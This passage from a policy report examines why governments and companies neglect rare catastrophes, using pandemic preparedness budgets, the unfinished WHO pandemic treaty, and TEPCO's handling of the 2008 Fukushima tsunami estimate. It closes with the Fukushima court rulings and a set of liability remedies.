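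But a legislator who misjudges what voters want can still be right about what will win votes. If people favour prevention in surveys but never learn who funded it, a politician who concentrates on relief is responding sensibly to incentives. Correcting the politician's beliefs would then change little unless voters also found out about the spending.

The short-terms explanation is that politicians neglect prevention because most of its benefits come after they leave office. The available evidence gives it less support than the other two explanations. Voters did not reward projects that finished within a term, and they ignored some kinds of relief that worked immediately. However, these findings are about voters, and none of the studies observed whether politicians chose projects according to when the benefits would appear.

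Experiments could separate the three explanations. Researchers could test whether voters overlook prevention by writing to randomly chosen households before an election about the incumbent's local spending on it, then checking whether the incumbent did better in those neighbourhoods. They could test whether politicians misjudge voters by sending some legislators poll results from their own districts and comparing their later budget votes with those of other legislators. A test of short terms would have to compare projects that are equally visible and useful but differ in timing. If officials favour projects that will show results just before an election over those that will show results just after it, the electoral calendar is affecting their choices.

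An experiment that Gilens and colleagues describe comes close to testing the role of publicity. Researchers told some local officials, chosen at random, that a newspaper had covered an infrastructure failure that caused flooding. Those officials became more willing to support repairs that required a substantial tax increase. News coverage can therefore affect politicians directly, even if it doesn't change how people vote. But the coverage was of a failure that had already happened, and newspapers have no earlier case to cover when a catastrophe is unprecedented.

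### From floods to events without precedent

Floods and storms are common enough for voters and politicians to learn from them. In 95% of the cases that Healy and Malhotra examined, a county had suffered at least one disaster causing $50,000 or more of damage in the three years before an election. That record of damage let researchers estimate what preparedness saves. There is no such record for an event that has never happened, so a politician who wanted to prevent one would have to defend the cost with theoretical estimates.

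The mismatch with political terms also gets worse as events become rarer. Protection against a flood with a yearly chance of 1 in 100 has about a 4% chance of being needed within a four-year term. For an event with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, the chance is about 0.4%. Short terms could therefore matter more for uncommons risks than they seem to for floods, even if they explain only a small part of the American data.

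Public support for prevention might carry over better. Several people in the 2021 survey explained their answers with the proverb that an ounce of prevention is worth a pound of cure. The proverb applies to asteroids as well as hurricanes, and even more strongly to human extinction, because no relief is possible afterwards. But the 69% who put prevention first were choosing only between prevention and relief for familiar kinds of disaster. The low rank that Americans gave extinction in the survey by Coleman and colleagues suggests that many would choose a hospital over an asteroid defence.

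It is also harder for a government to show that it has prevented a catastrophe nobody has ever seen. After a storm, a mayor can point to a neighbourhood that stayed dry behind its new floodwall while the next one flooded. Without such a comparison, the government's opponents can say that the money was wasted.

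## Pandemic preparedness: protecting people no one can name

Pandemics are rarer than floods but far more common than asteroid impacts. Influenza caused pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, and Covid-19 began spreading at the end of 2019. Governments can prepare for the next one by watching for new pathogens, developing vaccines, storing masks and drugs, and planning how hospitals will cope, but nobody knows whose lives this will save.

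If people neglect pandemics only because they don't remember one, Covid-19 should have ended the neglect, at least for a while. But if the cause is the lack of an affected constituency, one pandemic may change little, because most of the next one's victims still don't know they will be victims.

### Who organises and who does not

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why large groups often fail to pursue an interest that all their members share. Suppose a safety rule is worth $10 to each of 300 million people and would cost one industry $500 million. The rule is worth $3 billion in total, but nobody will spend a week lobbying for $10, and anyone who does nothing still benefits if others succeed. The industry will hire lobbyists to oppose the rule because it stands to lose $500 million.

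The political scientist James Q. Wilson later sorted policies by how widely their costs and benefits are spread.

| | Few people benefit | Many people benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **Few people pay** | Organised groups fight each other. | Opponents organise and supporters do not, so the policy usually needs a scandal, a crisis or a determined campaigner. |
| **Many people pay** | Beneficiaries organise and taxpayers do not, so the beneficiaries usually win. | Neither side organises, and the result depends largely on public opinion. |

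The costs and benefits of pandemic preparedness fall on different groups depending on the measure. Stricter rules for poultry farms or laboratories impose costs on a few businesses and protect everyone. Taxpayers in general pay for disease surveillance, although within a fixed budget the money may have to come from a programme with its own defenders. When a government buys a vaccine for its stockpile, one company may receive most of the money. If the constituency explanation is right, governments will neglect some kinds of preparedness more than others, and will do best at buying things that a company wants to sell.

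### Predictable and unpredictable deaths

Philosophers and economists distinguish identified lives, such as those of trapped miners, from statistical lives, which belong to people nobody can name in advance. In a 2016 article, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, with Nicholas Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt, divided statistical lives into predictable and unpredictable ones. They are predictable if someone can forecast fairly accurately how many people will die, and unpredictable if most likely nobody will die but there is a small chance that many will.

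An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Pollution from a power station gives each of a million people a 1-in-100,000 chance of death each year. A laboratory has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of releasing a virus that kills a million people. Both have an expected loss of ten deaths a year, but the power station will kill between 4 and 16 people almost every year, while the laboratory has a 99.97% chance of killing nobody in thirty years.

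Lipsitch and colleagues argued that society usually takes more care of the predictable lives, for two main reasons. First, common ways of estimating low probabilities tend to produce figures that are too low. A country with 1,000 such laboratories has a 90% chance of going ten years without an accident, and an official who relied on that accident-free record would put the risk at zero. Second, people can have rational incentives to act as if the probability were lower than it is. A laboratory director who skimps on safety saves money every year and will almost certainly retire before an accident happens.

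Lipsitch and colleagues saw no ethical reason to protect unpredictable lives less, and noted that risks too remote to worry any one decision-maker can add up for society. Over thirty years, the 1,000 laboratories together have about a 26% chance of at least one accident. The researchers regarded the lack of protection as a market failure that regulation or other social policies might correct.

The distinction also helps explain why some statistical lives gain advocates. Drunk drivers kill people every year, leaving more bereaved families. Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980 after a drunk driver killed her daughter. When deaths come from an unpredictable catastrophe, there are no bereaved families to start such a group until after it happens.

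### Warnings before 2020

Governments had many warnings about pandemics before Covid-19, and acted on some of them. In November 2005, as bird flu spread in Asia, President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for an influenza pandemic. Congress provided about $6.1 billion within a year, much of it for vaccines and antiviral drugs. In 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, President Barack Obama warned that a deadly airborne disease would probably come one day.

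In 2016, an international commission organised by the US National Academy of Medicine estimated that pandemics would cost the world economy an average of $60 billion a year. It recommended spending an extra $4.5 billion a year on preparation, roughly 60 cents per person worldwide. In September 2019, White House economists estimated that an influenza pandemic could kill half a million Americans and cost up to $3.8 trillion. The same month, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, set up by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank, warned that a fast-moving respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people.

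Officials had also rehearsed for a pandemic. After a 2016 exercise called Cygnus, British officials concluded that the country could not cope with a severe influenza pandemic. In 2019, American federal agencies and twelve states took part in Crimson Contagion, an exercise in which an imaginary influenza virus from China killed 586,000 Americans. It exposed confusion about who was in charge and shortages of money and protective equipment. That October, Johns Hopkins University and two partners staged Event 201, an exercise in which a new coronavirus killed 65 million people.

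This record is hard to reconcile with the idea that officials simply failed to imagine a pandemic. Their spending was also uneven. The American stockpile handed out about 85 million high-filtration masks during the 2009 influenza pandemic and had not replaced most of them by 2020. For much of that period, according to a New York Times investigation, almost half of the stockpile's budget went to anthrax vaccine from one company, Emergent BioSolutions. Emergent lobbied for the purchases, while nobody lobbied as hard for masks. The availability heuristic could also have played a part, since letters containing anthrax had killed five Americans in 2001.

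### American budgets after Covid-19

Emergency money follows outbreaks closely. According to KFF's *Breaking Down the U.S. Global Health Budget by Program Area* (2026), Congress provided $5.4 billion for work abroad on Ebola in fiscal year 2015, $1.1 billion for Zika in 2016, and, for Covid-19, $1.2 billion in 2020 and $9.4 billion in 2021. Much of this money was for relief, so a fall in funding after the emergency is not a sign of neglect. Annual budgets are a better measure of preparedness.

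Two agencies run most of the American programmes. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks diseases and supports state health departments. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) develops and stores medical supplies. ASPR includes BARDA, which pays for the later stages of vaccine and drug development, and Project BioShield, which buys the products. According to the Congressional Research Service (2023), CDC's core budget rose by 9.3% in 2023, from about $8.5 billion. CDC's later figures come from an updated Congressional Research Service (2024) analysis. The other amounts come from ASPR's *Operating Plan for FY 2024*, ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026) and, for BioShield before 2026, the Alliance for Biosecurity's *FY2026 Appropriations Request* (2025).

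| Fiscal year | CDC core budget | ASPR total | BARDA | Project BioShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $9.27 billion | $3.63 billion | $950 million | $820 million |
| 2024 | $9.25 billion | $3.63 billion | $1,015 million | $825 million |
| 2025 | $9.25 billion | $3.63 billion | $1,015 million | $825 million |
| 2026 | $9.23 billion | $3.69 billion | $1,050 million | $850 million |
| 2027 (president's request) | $6.4 billion | $3.34 billion | $760 million | $725 million |

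Annual spending rose after the pandemic and then stayed almost level, losing value only through inflation. President Donald Trump proposed $2.83 billion for ASPR in 2026, but Congress provided $3.69 billion. For 2027, the administration again asked for large cuts. Trust for America's Health calculated that these included a 31% reduction in CDC's functions (*Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System*, 2026). In *The President's 2027 Budget wants the destroy the CDC again* (2026), the physician Jeremy Faust wrote that he expected Congress to reject the accompanying reorganisation of the health department again.

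But capacity has fallen in ways the budget totals do not show. By May 2026, CDC had about 3,600 fewer staff than in autumn 2024, a fall of 28%. In March 2025, the health department also moved to take back about $11.4 billion in Covid-era grants that CDC managed. *Ready or Not* (McKillop, Farberman and Lieberman, 2026) reports that $8.9 billion of this supported laboratories and disease surveillance. Courts blocked the terminations for the states that sued.

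Congress also did not approve either of two proposals for the larger system that officials wanted. President Joe Biden's administration published a $65 billion preparedness plan in 2021, and in 2023 it requested $20 billion over five years (HHS, *Public Health and Social Services Emergency Fund*). Many provisions of the main American preparedness law expired in September 2023, and Congress extended several only temporarily, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

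In ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), federal agencies estimated that they needed $66.9 billion from 2025 to 2029 for vaccines, drugs and other medical products. That is $33.5 billion more than they would get if funding stayed at the level proposed for 2026. They acknowledged that funding had never met all their requirements. But agencies have an interest in asking for more, and they made this estimate without considering other uses for the money.

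Expected loss offers an independent check. Covid-19 killed about 1.2 million Americans. If a pandemic that deadly comes once a century, it kills 12,000 Americans a year on average. At $7 million a life, the figure used earlier for American regulations, the loss is:

12,000 × $7 million = $84 billion a year

The agencies' shortfall averages $6.7 billion a year, which is 8% of this amount. The extra spending would pay for itself if it reduced deaths in the next pandemic by 8%, even without counting illness or economic damage. Faster vaccines could plausibly achieve that, but nobody has measured the effect, so the case that preparedness is neglected is strong but not certain.

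Differences between programmes give some support to the constituency explanation. Grants that help state and local health departments prepare for emergencies fell from $918 million in 2003 to $735 million in 2023, a drop of about half after inflation, according to Trust for America's Health (2023). Trust for America's Health (2022) calculated that funding for hospital preparedness had fallen by 62% after inflation. Project BioShield, which buys products from companies, began with $5.6 billion for ten years, or $560 million a year on average. Its funding roughly kept pace with inflation, reaching $820 million in 2023. The Alliance for Biosecurity, which represents such companies, has asked Congress to raise that amount to $1 billion.

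Another possible reason for the difference is that states can pay for their own health departments, but only a government will buy large amounts of smallpox vaccine.

### Aid and the unfinished pandemic treaty

International health aid rose and fell much more sharply. It held steady at about $50 billion a year before Covid-19, peaked at about $80 billion in 2021 and returned to roughly $50 billion by 2024, according to a researcher in CSIS's *The CommonHealth Live! on Financing Global Health in 2025*. Devpolicy's *New and important research findings about global health financing* (2025) reports that aid then dropped to $39.1 billion in 2025 and that forecasters expect $36.2 billion in 2030. The OECD's *The latest 2026 ODA projections reveal aid for health* (2026), which uses a separate measure, projects that health aid in 2026 will be 63% below its 2022 peak, a level last seen in 2008.

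Most of this money goes to treating existing diseases. The World Bank hosts a separate Pandemic Fund to help poorer countries prepare. The fund began in 2022 with about $2 billion in pledges, while the World Bank and WHO had estimated that countries needed another $10.5 billion in international funding a year. The United States kept its contribution for 2026 at the 2024 level, according to KFF's *Global Health Funding in the FY 2026 National Security, Department of State* (2026).

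The main new institution is the Pandemic Agreement, a binding treaty that WHO members adopted on 20 May 2025. Countries cannot yet sign it, because they have not agreed on an annex about sharing pathogens and the products made from them. Under the planned system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccines, drugs and tests available to WHO during a pandemic and donate at least half of that share.

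Countries missed their first deadline for the annex, in May 2026. In September they were still debating which pathogens the system should cover, which laboratories and databases should take part, and whom an advisory group should report to (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). One of the treaty's architects warned against delay (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). After two more weeks of talks in November, the Brazilian ambassador reported considerable progress on access to pathogens and benefit sharing (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). The new target is May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

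The United States has left WHO and is making its own arrangements. By mid-January 2026 it had signed health agreements with 15 African governments that also require those governments to share pathogens, according to Think Global Health's *One Year Post-USAID, Global Health Funding Stuck in Limbo*.

Governments have spent years on the negotiations, so neglect alone does not explain why they are slow. Poorer countries fear giving away samples and then waiting for vaccines, as many did during Covid-19, and manufacturers have patents and sales to protect. Both groups know what they could lose from a bad annex, but nobody can know in advance that they would die because of a delay.

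### What organised patients changed

HIV also spread around the world, but people can learn that they have it, and many live with it for years. In 1987, activists in New York founded ACT UP, which demanded faster research and access to treatment. In October 1988, more than a thousand protesters surrounded the headquarters of the US Food and Drug Administration. Officials later let more patients take promising drugs before approval. In 1990, Congress passed a law to pay for HIV care and named it after Ryan White, an Indiana teenager who had died of AIDS that year.

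People with HIV abroad could not vote in American elections, but activists, doctors and churches campaigned for them. In 2003, President Bush launched PEPFAR, the American programme against HIV in poorer countries, which became the largest effort by any country against a single disease. In 2026, the United States provided $5.2 billion for HIV worldwide and $1.1 billion for global health security, which covers preparedness for new diseases abroad.

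That gap may not be evidence of neglect. HIV kills about 630,000 people a year. WHO estimated that Covid-19 caused about 15 million deaths in its first two years. If such a pandemic comes once a century, the expected loss is 150,000 deaths a year, about a quarter of the toll from HIV. The division of money is close to proportional to these deaths. It looks less generous to preparedness if such pandemics come every fifty years, and more generous if one also counts the people with HIV who would die without treatment.

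The Trump administration treated the two causes differently in its plans for 2026. It said it would preserve PEPFAR funding for "current beneficiaries", according to KFF, but the same plan eliminated CDC's Global Health Center, which had a budget of $693 million. Cutting HIV treatment would endanger identifiable people who take the drugs every day, whereas no one can identify in advance the people who would be protected by stopping a future outbreak.

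Having a constituency did not fully protect HIV programmes from cuts. The American contribution to the Global Fund, which fights HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, fell from $2 billion in 2023 to $1.25 billion in 2026. Meanwhile, health security's share of the American global health budget grew from 3% to 10% over the past decade. Organised patients seem to have secured a high level of HIV spending, but their influence does not explain every change in that spending.

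### The preparedness paradox

Successful prevention can make preparation look unnecessary, because the harm that would have justified it never happens. This is called the preparedness paradox. Engineers spent years correcting computers that might have failed on 1 January 2000. When few serious failures occurred, many people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated.

The mistake is to treat the lack of harm as if nobody had prepared. Suppose someone thinks a warning has a 50% chance of being correct, and that preparation prevents the harm from a real threat nine times in ten. If the country prepares and no harm follows, the chance that the threat was real is:

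(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 47%

When people prepare for a threat and no harm follows, the lack of harm should barely change a person's opinion about whether the threat was real. Someone who forgets about the preparation will reason that a real threat would have caused harm, and conclude that the warning was false.

Sometimes, though, the warning was false. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine influenza that never spread widely, and the vaccine caused a rare nerve disorder in some of them. Comparing countries can help distinguish a false warning from successful prevention. Critics of the computer repairs noted that countries that spent much less also had few failures, which suggests that some of the work was unnecessary. No such comparison is possible when health workers stop a pandemic at its source, because the disease never reaches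 other countries.

Agencies partly avoid the problem by counting what they produce. ASPR, for example, reported in 2026 that BARDA had helped 110 products gain approval or clearance. This proves that the funding yielded products, but not that it prevented a pandemic.

The paradox explains neglect better after a success than after a failure. Covid-19 killed millions of people, so few could conclude that the world had prepared too much. The paradox may still have affected opinions about particular measures, because people in a place that kept deaths low by closing schools and businesses saw less evidence that the closures were needed.

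### Did Covid-19 teach governments to prepare?

Some governments had learned from earlier outbreaks. SARS killed 73 people in Taiwan in 2003, and the government then created a command centre to coordinate its response to epidemics. After MERS killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, the country changed its law to let laboratories use new tests quickly in an emergency. Both countries responded unusually fast in early 2020. The earlier outbreaks were small enough for governments to study and correct their mistakes, and recent enough for the same officials to remember.

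Covid-19 had a weaker effect on American budgets. Preparedness budgets rose once and stayed level, while international aid fell suddenly in 2025. Fading memory does not explain this pattern well, because it would suggest a gradual decline, like that of insurance sales over several years after a flood. A 67% cut in American funding accounted for most of the 21% fall in health aid in 2025, according to Think Global Health (2025). The cuts were part of a general reduction in foreign aid, and Health Policy Watch's *Record ODA Cuts* reports a projected fall of another 5.8% in all aid in 2026. Ordinary budget politics therefore explains much of the international decline without any special neglect of pandemics.

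Partisanship explains who proposed the cuts better than it explains what Congress did. A Democratic Congress failed to fund Biden's plan in 2021 and 2022, and a Republican Congress rejected most of Trump's proposed cuts in 2026. Republican-led and Democratic-led states both depend on the federal money. Healthbeat's *White House calls this 9/11-era fund wasteful* (2025) reports that Texas received more than $20 million for hospital preparedness in 2025 and that a state official doubted Texas could replace it soon.

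Organisations that receive preparedness money can campaign for it as a group, even if the people it will save cannot. The CDC Coalition and other groups, 165 organisations in total, asked Congress for $11.6 billion for CDC in the 2027 budget. Health departments and hospitals have good reason to defend grants they already receive, but less reason to fight for a system that does not exist. This would explain why budgets survive proposed cuts but do not grow.

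Distrust may also have held spending back. Pew Research Center surveys found that the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in late 2023. By September 2021, at least 26 states had passed laws limiting the powers of health officials. The business owners and parents who objected to closures knew exactly what they had lost, so the pandemic gave opponents of some public health measures a constituency. But most Americans still favoured prevention over relief for epidemics in 2023, and people who opposed closing schools did not necessarily oppose buying vaccines. To find out how much distrust affected budgets, researchers would have to compare the votes of legislators from districts with similar politics but different levels of distrust.

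## The Fukushima tsunami estimate: an expert warning and the limits of liability

Unlike the future victims of a pandemic, people who live near a nuclear plant know who they are, and they can sue its operator after an accident. At the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, the prospect of lawsuits did not make the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), careful enough. In 2008, three years before a tsunami wrecked the plant, TEPCO received a calculation that one could flood the site.

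### Why a larger disaster can cost a company no more

Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a plant with a 0.1% chance each year of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage.

Expected harm: 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year

Expected liability: 0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million a year

The company can lose only what it owns, so it bears 1% of the expected harm. A safety system that removed the risk for $100 million a year would save the public ten times its cost, but the company would spend $100 million to save itself $10 million. The company would also gain nothing from a measure that cut the damage from $1 trillion to $100 billion, because either amount would bankrupt it. Wiener calls this underdeterrence, one of his three causes of neglect.

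Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, also point out that courts generally award damages only for foreseeable harm, and a catastrophe may be so rare that nobody could have anticipated it. American law at the time capped liability for an oil spill at $75 million unless the company had been grossly negligent, although BP set up a $20 billion fund after its 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Nuclear operators had to buy only $375 million of private insurance, but the industry would also contribute to a larger fund after an accident.

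### Two readings of a short record

When TEPCO obtained approval for Fukushima Daiichi between 1966 and 1972, it planned for water 3.1 metres above normal sea level, the height of a tsunami that had come from Chile. The main buildings stood on ground 10 metres above the sea, with the emergency generators on their ground floors or in their basements.

A much larger tsunami had struck the coast in 869, during the Jogan era. The Japan Times (2012) gives the earthquake's estimated magnitude as 8.3 and the death toll as about 1,000. After eleven centuries, communities no longer remembered the disaster, so researchers had to reconstruct it from old chronicles and the sand the tsunami left inland.

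In February 2002, a committee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, which included employees of TEPCO and other power companies, published a method for estimating tsunamis at nuclear plants. The method started from the worst tsunami known to have affected each site and assumed that no tsunamis would originate along the deep trench off Fukushima, where none had been recorded. Using this method, TEPCO increased its estimate to between 5.4 and 5.7 metres and raised some pumps to match.

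Five months later, the government's Earthquake Research Committee concluded instead that an earthquake capable of causing a large tsunami could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, because the trench had much the same structure along its length. Three earthquakes there had caused large tsunamis since 1600, in 1611, 1677 and 1896, and the committee put the probability of another somewhere in the trench at about 20% in thirty years. For the stretch off Fukushima the probability was 6%, according to Kaido in *The TEPCO Shareholders’ Lawsuit*. In 2003 the committee graded its estimates of location and probability C, or slightly low in reliability, because it had so few earthquakes to go on.

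Both groups worked from about four hundred years of records, which showed no tsunami off Fukushima. The engineers took this absence as a reason to leave that stretch out, while the seismologists took it as a gap in a short record. The engineers' method thus built unavailability into a technical standard, whatever individual engineers believed about tsunamis.

### The 15.7-metre estimate

In September 2006, the nuclear regulator told companies to check their plants against a new guide, which required them to consider tsunamis that were extremely rare but could occur during a plant's lifetime. TEPCO had an affiliated company calculate what the 2002 assessment implied for Fukushima Daiichi. According to the Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgments of the Supreme Court* (2022), the affiliate reported to TEPCO around April 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.707 metres above sea level at the southeast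 of the site and leave water about 2.6 metres deep beside the Unit 4 reactor building.

Kaido, a lawyer for shareholders who later sued TEPCO's executives, describes the trial court's findings on the company's response. In February 2008, civil engineers told a meeting attended by the president that they intended to protect the plant against such a tsunami. They proposed measures in June and July to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, but in July he decided instead to have the Japan Society of Civil Engineers study the 2002 assessment. TEPCO took no measures against the larger wave while it waited.

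Managers had reasons to doubt the figure. According to Nuclear Engineering International, TEPCO maintained that the calculation was a trial that assumed severe conditions without a reasonable model of where the wave would start. The calculation placed the 1896 earthquake, which happened farther north, off Fukushima. Researchers studying the Jogan tsunami also said they needed more surveys to locate its source. According to TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources*, a company survey completed in 2010 found no Jogan sediment in the south of the prefecture.

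The government's investigation committee reported that staff had told Muto a seawall would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years. Even if Muto had approved it at once, the wall would not have been ready by March 2011. Shutting down the reactors in the meantime would have been harder still, because an earthquake in 2007 had already shut down TEPCO's largest plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. One of the civil engineers, Toshiaki Sakai, told other power companies that Muto's decision depended on how TEPCO would manage if its Fukushima plants also stopped.

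Installing watertight doors and sealing openings around the generators would have been quicker. Kaido notes that the operators of the Hamaoka and Tokai Daini plants had taken such measures before 2011.

A rough calculation suggests that the seawall was worth building too. A 6% chance over thirty years is about 0.2% a year. The trial court later put TEPCO's losses from the accident at 13.3 trillion yen, so the expected loss was:

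0.002 × 13.3 trillion yen ≈ 27 billion yen a year

At that rate, a wall costing 50 billion yen would pay for itself in about two years. Even if the seismologists had only a one-in-five chance of being right, the expected loss would still be more than 5 billion yen a year. These calculations use an accident cost that nobody knew in 2008, and they assume that any tsunami of the estimated size would cause a full-scale accident. Justice Koichi Kusano of the Supreme Court thought the plant might well have survived such a wave without serious damage.

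Muto's request for more research was defensible, and he did not dismiss the warning as too unlikely to matter. The neglect was leaving the generators exposed for years while the research went on.

### From the estimate to the accident

TEPCO's president and chairman heard at a February 2009 meeting that credible experts thought a very large tsunami was possible. That June, the tsunami researcher Yukinobu Okamura told a regulatory panel that it was unacceptable to have ignored the Jogan evidence. On 3 March 2011, staff from TEPCO and two other nuclear operators asked officials to alter a draft government report warning that a similar tsunami could strike. The Japan Times reported that the government panel then softened the wording.

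The earthquake came eight days later. It had a magnitude of 9.0, the largest recorded in Japan. The tsunami left water up to 5.5 metres deep around the main buildings, twice the depth in the 2008 estimate. The flooding disabled the emergency generators, and three reactors melted down. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

Japanese law already made nuclear operators liable for accidents without proof of negligence, and set no upper limit on what they might owe. But it required TEPCO to hold insurance or other security of only 120 billion yen for each plant. In January 2026, according to Japan IR's *Tokyo Electric Power Company Holdings, Incorporated* (2026), the company put its total compensation bill at 13.67 trillion yen, 114 times that amount. The state had supplied about 10 trillion yen by 2022 so that TEPCO could pay the victims. According to 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度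 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026), government auditors expect the state to recover its money in the 2050 financial year at the earliest, and fifteen years later if TEPCO's share price stays where it is.

### What the judges thought foreseeable

Residents sued the state for failing to regulate TEPCO, shareholders sued the executives on the company's behalf, and a citizens' panel forced a criminal trial after prosecutors had declined to bring charges. The cases depended on how people should have responded to the 2002 assessment and the 2008 calculation.

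| Date | Case | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Residents against the state | Supreme Court | The state is not liable. |
| July 2022 | Shareholders against executives | Tokyo District Court | Four executives must pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen. |
| March 2025 | Criminal negligence | Supreme Court | The acquittals of two executives stand. |
| June 2025 | Shareholders against executives | Tokyo High Court | The four executives owe nothing. |

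In the residents' case, the Supreme Court did not decide whether the tsunami was foreseeable. The majority asked what would have happened if the government had ordered TEPCO to act. They thought the company would have built a seawall, mostly on the southeast side, to stop the estimated wave. The real tsunami was much larger and also came over the east side, so the majority concluded the accident would probably have happened anyway.

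Justice Mamoru Miura disagreed, reasoning that any wave that flooded the site was likely to knock out the generators, so officials needed to foresee only a flood, not the exact wave of 2011. Miura thought they could have foreseen one by 2003 and should have required waterproofing as well as a wall. Miura cited an international safety goal for existing reactors, under which severe core damage should occur no more than about once in 10,000 years of operation. A 0.2% yearly chance of a flood that caused such damage would be twenty times that limit.

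The Tokyo District Court took a similar view of the executives a month later. It accepted that Muto could reasonably ask for further study, but not that TEPCO could do nothing in the meantime. The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022) reports that the judges thought a nuclear operator had a duty to prevent an accident even if the possibility was remote. On this view, the duty of care grows with the possible harm, as in an expected-loss calculation.

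The judges in the 2025 cases required a stronger warning before holding executives liable. In the criminal case, which concerned the deaths of 44 elderly patients during or after the evacuation, the Supreme Court found that the 2002 assessment was not reliable enough for executives to predict a tsunami of the size that struck, Newsday reported. The Tokyo High Court similarly ruled that the assessment was not pressing enough to require immediate measures, and that the executives' lack of urgency was understandable, according to AP (2025). CNIC's *News Watch*, published by a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, reports that the court also considered how halting the reactors would affect electricity supplies and prices.

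This kind of test works like the threshold below which some people treat a small probability as zero. If a warning does not meet the test, the executives owe nothing, however large the possible harm. Hiroyuki Kawai, a lawyer for the shareholders, objected that nobody can predict earthquakes and tsunamis reliably even now, so by this logic nobody could ever be liable. But judges who know that a disaster happened can easily overestimate how clear the warning was. The 2002 assessment was one of several expert opinions, and the government's disaster planners had not included an earthquake off Fukushima in their own plans.

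Hamabe notes in *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima* that the High Court was willing to consider holding TEPCO's current directors liable if a similar accident happened again. Once an accident has happened, another like it is foreseeable, so liability based on foreseeability may work only after the first disaster of its kind. The shareholders have appealed to the Supreme Court.

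Lower courts have continued to clear the state. In September 2026, an Osaka court rejected 221 evacuees' claims against the government and ordered TEPCO to pay some of them a total of about 90 million yen, compared with the 2.9 billion yen the group had sought (张, 2026, *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*).

Even the 2022 award could have had only a limited effect on executives' behaviour, because it came to 3.3 trillion yen for each of the four, and no executive could pay even a thousandth of that.

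### Did weak liability cause the delay?

The inquiry commission appointed by Japan's parliament, NAIIC, found that TEPCO judged tsunami risk by whether it could halt the company's reactors or weaken its position in lawsuits, and ignored the risk to public health. This fits underdeterrence, but it also suggests that the threat of lawsuits can discourage a company from disclosing a danger. Publishing a frightening estimate gives opponents evidence for closing the plant now, whereas the accident will probably never happen.

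Limited liability explains only part of TEPCO's inaction. The company's shares were worth more than 3 trillion yen just before the accident, and their owners lost most of that. A 0.2% yearly chance of losing 3 trillion yen is an expected loss of 6 billion yen a year, so an owner who cared only about the shares and believed the seismologists should have been willing to pay for waterproof doors. Underdeterrence explains why such an owner would spend less than the public would want, but not why TEPCO did nothing about the larger wave. TEPCO's doubts about the estimate and the immediate cost of a shutdown probably mattered as much as limited liability. The regulator was also weak. NAIIC found that it had let companies apply safety rules voluntarily and had helped them justify omitting precautions.

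Fukushima cannot be used to separate these causes, because the accident changed both the law and people's view of the danger. Texas provides a better test. In the early 2000s, it began requiring oil and gas producers to post a bond or similar security against the cost of cleaning up. This made it harder to escape that cost through bankruptcy, while the hazards of drilling stayed the same. The economist Judson Boomhower found in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) that small producers' environmental record improved substantially and that they produced less. Larger companies with better records took over most of the lost production. These results match what underdeterrence predicts, but they concern leaking wells rather than catastrophes.

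### Minimum resources, strict liability and a risk tax

Viscusi and Zeckhauser propose a two-tier remedy. The first tier makes a single company, such as the operator of a plant or well, strictly liable for all the damage, meaning it pays whether or not it was careless. The company must also prove that its assets and insurance could cover most accidents. They suggest using the cost of the industry's worst accident so far as a starting point for the amount it must be able to cover. The second tier is a yearly tax equal to the expected damage beyond what the company could pay. The money goes into a fund for victims.

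Suppose the law requires the company in the earlier example to have $20 billion available, so that it adds $10 billion of insurance to its own $10 billion. If the insurer charges only the expected cost of claims, the company's yearly costs become:

| Cost to the company | Calculation | Amount a year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss of its own assets | 0.1% × $10 billion | $10 million |
| Insurance premium | 0.1% × $10 billion | $10 million |
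| Risk tax | 0.1% × $980 billion | $980 million |
| Total | | $1 billion |

The total equals the expected harm. If the company halves the probability of an accident, and the insurer and tax office notice, the company saves $500 million a year, which makes the $100 million safety system clearly worth buying.

Before 2011, Japan already had strict liability with no cap, but it lacked an adequate financial requirement and a risk tax. With 3 trillion yen of its own to lose, TEPCO would have owed a tax of about 20 billion yen a year if officials had accepted the seismologists' probability, and almost nothing for this risk if they had accepted the engineers' method. People would still argue about the probability under such a tax, but tax officials would have to settle it before an accident, rather than a court afterward.

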